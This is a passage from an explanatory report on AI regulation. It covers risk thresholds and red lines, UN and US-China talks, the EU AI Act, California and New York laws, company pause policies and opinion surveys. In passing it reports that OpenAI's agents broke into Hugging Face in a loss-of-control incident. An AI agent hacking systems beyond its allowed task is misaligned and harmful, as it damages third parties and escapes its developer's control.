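Many governments and companies prefer risk thresholds, which are less absolute than red lines. *AI governance through global red lines* reports that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds that AI systems must not cross without effective mitigation. Under such a threshold, a company could release a model that is very good at hacking if its safeguards made the remaining risk small enough.

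A threshold lets regulators compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. Russell told Gilman that the Chernobyl disaster killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars in today's money, and that a cyberattack on a national power grid might do comparable damage. If one break-in in 10,000 led to a disaster of this size, an agent that broke in once a year would cause an expected 0.4 deaths and $100 million in losses each year. A regulator might find this risk far too high for an agent that books flights but accept it for one that prevented more attacks than it caused.

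But nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 10,000 or one in a million, and a company will tend to prefer the lower estimate. Companies can also move thresholds they set themselves. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Another alternative is to rely on product liability, so that companies pay for the harm they cause and decide how much to spend on safety. This could work for the airline, which could sue for its losses, but it works badly for a disaster that costs a trillion dollars, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full.

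Supporters of thresholds and supporters of red lines disagree less than they seem to. Russell compares his standard to those for aircraft and nuclear power, where regulators accept a very small probability of disaster, so in practice a red line also needs a tolerated rate of violations. Supporters of thresholds would count both the developer's safeguards and the system's benefits in the system's favour. Russell would count the safeguards if the developer could prove that they work, but he would not accept usefulness as a substitute for proof that the system isn't dangerous.

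A regulator could set different rules for break-ins depending on the target. It could forbid agents to attack power grids and hospitals, and keep an agent off the market unless its developer could give evidence that its failure rate was tiny. For an ordinary company's server, such as an airline's, it could allow a higher failure rate and leave the rest to the courts. An agent with free access to the internet might still fail the stricter test, because anything that lets it reach the airline's server may also let it reach a hospital's.

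## What laws, agreements and surveys show about support for these demands

Most of Russell's demands require government enforcement, and one country's rules have little effect on models trained in another. Since 2023, he and his colleagues have therefore also asked governments to agree on common rules.

### Scientists agree on red lines

In October 2023, Russell, Bengio and the prominent Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The 19 people who signed its statement wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models, and to require independent audits. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Russell's Senate testimony did not include that figure.

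When the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence announced the statement, Russell used blunter language than the statement did. If developers can't demonstrate safety, he said, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines. At the third, in Venice that September, the participants asked for a high-confidence safety case before the release of any model above a set capability level. This demand is close to Russell's standard, and senior Chinese scientists endorsed it. The participants signed as individuals, however, so this agreement among experts from rival countries doesn't show that their governments will agree.

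In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. CHAI organised the call with The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, according to the call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). On the call's website, the signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

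The call does not specify the red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, because an economist worried about unemployment and a computer scientist worried about losing control of AI could both sign. The same was true of the pause letter. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the red lines call, but the companies' chief executives did not.

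The earlier agreements that the organisers cited, on biological weapons and human cloning, offer limited encouragement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding. These cases suggest that governments can agree that something is unacceptable long before they agree on how to verify compliance. The Global Call asked them to do both within 15 months.

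### The end-of-2026 deadline

By late November 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement, and the UN's main proposal was for something weaker, at a later date. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

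Guterres wants independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. He is asking countries to adopt compatible rules, not identical ones. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the summit's closing declaration a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Red lines have nevertheless gained support inside the UN. Volker Türk, its human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The day after the Barbados summit, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI should meet the same standard (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). Russell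 draws the same comparison but asks for more than accountability, since a government can hold an airline to account after a crash has already happened.

Two leaders suggested ways to put pressure on companies without a treaty. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants an off switch to be a condition of buying an AI system. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

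A company would rather lose its customers in Barbados than rebuild its models, so this approach needs a large group of buyers. It also protects a country only from what it buys. Mottley said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, but her off switch would not stop that agent if somebody in another country were running it.

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, disagree about what the UN should do about AI. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) says China responded from the opposite position.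 The UN also holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all countries, but its next session is in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

America and China have made a little more progress with each other, agreeing in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. They could not settle on a name for the talks. The American announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese one uses "AI Dialogue".

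Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help a regulator but wouldn't require anyone to pass a test.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. This is the closest the two governments have come to a red line, although it limits how armies use AI rather than how an AI system behaves. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent applied it first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" in a single sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve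 humans, Bessent says* (2026). An autonomous drone that attacks one vehicle might break the first version and comply with the second.

The incident channel is closer to what Russell asked the Senate for, because it depends on companies reporting their failures. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes major companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

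If the channel had existed in July and OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, an American official could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents and told the government.

Talks on autonomous weapons suggest how long a binding agreement on AI could take. Guterres had wanted states to start negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. Instead, after 14 years of discussion, they agreed in November to keep talking until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the talks run by consensus, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. A global agreement on red lines would face the same difficulty. A smaller group of countries could go ahead alone, but its rules would bind developers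 elsewhere only if they wanted to sell to its members.

### The demands compared with the law

National and regional laws have gone further than international agreements. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those trained with the most computation. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws apply mainly to large companies that train the most advanced models.

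| Demand | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | No, but developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks | No, but developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | No, but developers must publish a safety framework |
| Licence | No, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | No | No, but developers must register |
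| Independent audit | Not routinely, though the Commission can appoint experts to test a model | No, but developers must disclose the role of outside testers | No |
| Removal from the market | The Commission can demand it | No | No |
| Duty to be able to switch a system off | Only for certain high-risk uses, and not before December 2027 | No | No |
| Dedicated agency | AI Office, inside the Commission | No, but the state's emergency services office receives incident reports | New office inside the state's financial regulator |

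None of these laws requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prove that the model is safe. The state laws mostly require disclosure. A Californian developer has to publish its plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The state does not decide whether the plan is good enough, so a developer that published a weak plan and followed it would mainly risk embarrassment.

The European law is closest to Russell's demands because the Commission can have a model withdrawn. But the Commission must first decide that withdrawal is necessary, so an unclear result favours the developer, the opposite of what Russell wants.

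The AI Act puts more of the burden on developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must document that a system meets the law's requirements before they sell it. In most cases, though, developers assess their own systems, and the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or later.

A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, fills some of the gaps for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They also promise that they will normally let outsiders test their most capable models. The promise about release resembles Russell's principle, except that the company decides what counts as acceptable.

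California's penalties are too small to change companies' spending the way Russell expected the threat of removal from the market to. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with annual sales of $10 billion takes in that much every 53 minutes. The European Commission can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide sales, or $300 million, but that is still a smaller threat than losing the European market.

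The attack on Hugging Face shows another gap. The European rules apply mainly to models on the market, and the model behind most of the attack was unreleased. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But they have to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The attack hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it on that ground.

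In September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on what he calls superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and to outside audits, which California does not require, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. Auditors also need a standard to check against. If a company promises only good internal controls, an auditor can confirm that the controls exist without learning whether its models are safe.

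### The companies' own rules

Several companies had already written rules for themselves. From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. This put some burden of proof on the company, because it was supposed to have the safeguards ready before continuing.

Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise when rivals are close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. OpenAI's exception for risky releases by competitors has the same weakness.

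Google DeepMind's framework is closer to Russell's demand in form. Before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's dangerous capability levels, the company reviews a safety case explaining how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. In 2025 it extended this practice to some large-scale internal uses. But DeepMind writes the safety case, sets the standard and decides whether the model has met it, like a drug company approving its own medicines.

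Anthropic paused some higher-risk training in August 2026, six months after dropping its pledge. A company can evidently pause without a promise, but outsiders could not have relied on it to do so. Guterres similarly warned that September that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

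### What the public says

Polls taken after the pause letter found more support than opposition, but the size of the majority varied with the question. In spring 2023 the polling firm YouGov tried several wordings, and between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 American adults what it considered a more neutral question. It estimated that 51% would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about two percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the polls. The wording probably explains some of it, and differences in how the two organisations chose and weighted their samples may also contribute.

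In the same survey, about 70% wanted the government to regulate AI roughly the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. People seem to prefer a familiar kind of regulator to a pause, even though the FDA's rule is stricter in one respect. It keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has the required evidence, however long that takes, whereas the pause would have ended after six months.

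The poll closest to Russell's demand came from the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. Of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or never build it. This figure combines two answers, and people who want no superhuman AI don't necessarily think proof is the right test. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, which is a reason to check the poll's wording closely but not to dismiss its result.

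"Until it is proven safe" is an easy phrase to support, since few people want a dangerous product. The question also concerned systems that nobody uses yet, so respondents gave nothing up by agreeing. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work might well want proof of safety before a company builds superhuman AI and still object to losing the chatbot under the same standard.

A question that mentions a trade-off is therefore more informative. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible. About 80% chose the rules. That is strong support for accepting some delay, but respondents did not have to say how much, and "more slowly" could mean two months or ten years.

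These answers are also weak evidence of how people vote. Someone can favour strict rules on AI and still choose a candidate entirely for their position on taxes or immigration. A senator who reads that 64% want proof of safety doesn't know how many of them would vote against a senator for opposing that requirement.

### What researchers say

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that Russell helped to organise. In the report's survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

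This figure shows that experts doubt current methods can produce AGI. People sometimes cite it as evidence that experts think the methods are inadequate, but the question did not ask whether they are safe. A respondent could have doubted that language models would ever become intelligent enough to be a serious danger, which is a reason to worry less. The survey also predates the models and incidents of 2026.

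In the same survey, 70% of the researchers opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people have full control of such systems, a proposal that resembles Russell's. "Full control" is a demanding condition and "halting research" sounds broader than delaying a product, so a question about release might have divided them differently. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, however, most of the public accepted another proposal similar to Russell's.

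Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. They described Russell's older argument, the King Midas problem, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. About 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Because the question was about this older argument, the result does not support his claim about imitation.

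The wording also affected the most widely reported result. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Support for the claim that half of AI researchers hold this view therefore depends on which phrasing is used.

The survey supports Russell most clearly on opacity. Only about 20% of the researchers thought users in 2028 would more likely than not be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Researchers who expect AI systems to remain opaque can still disagree about whether governments should keep such systems off the market.
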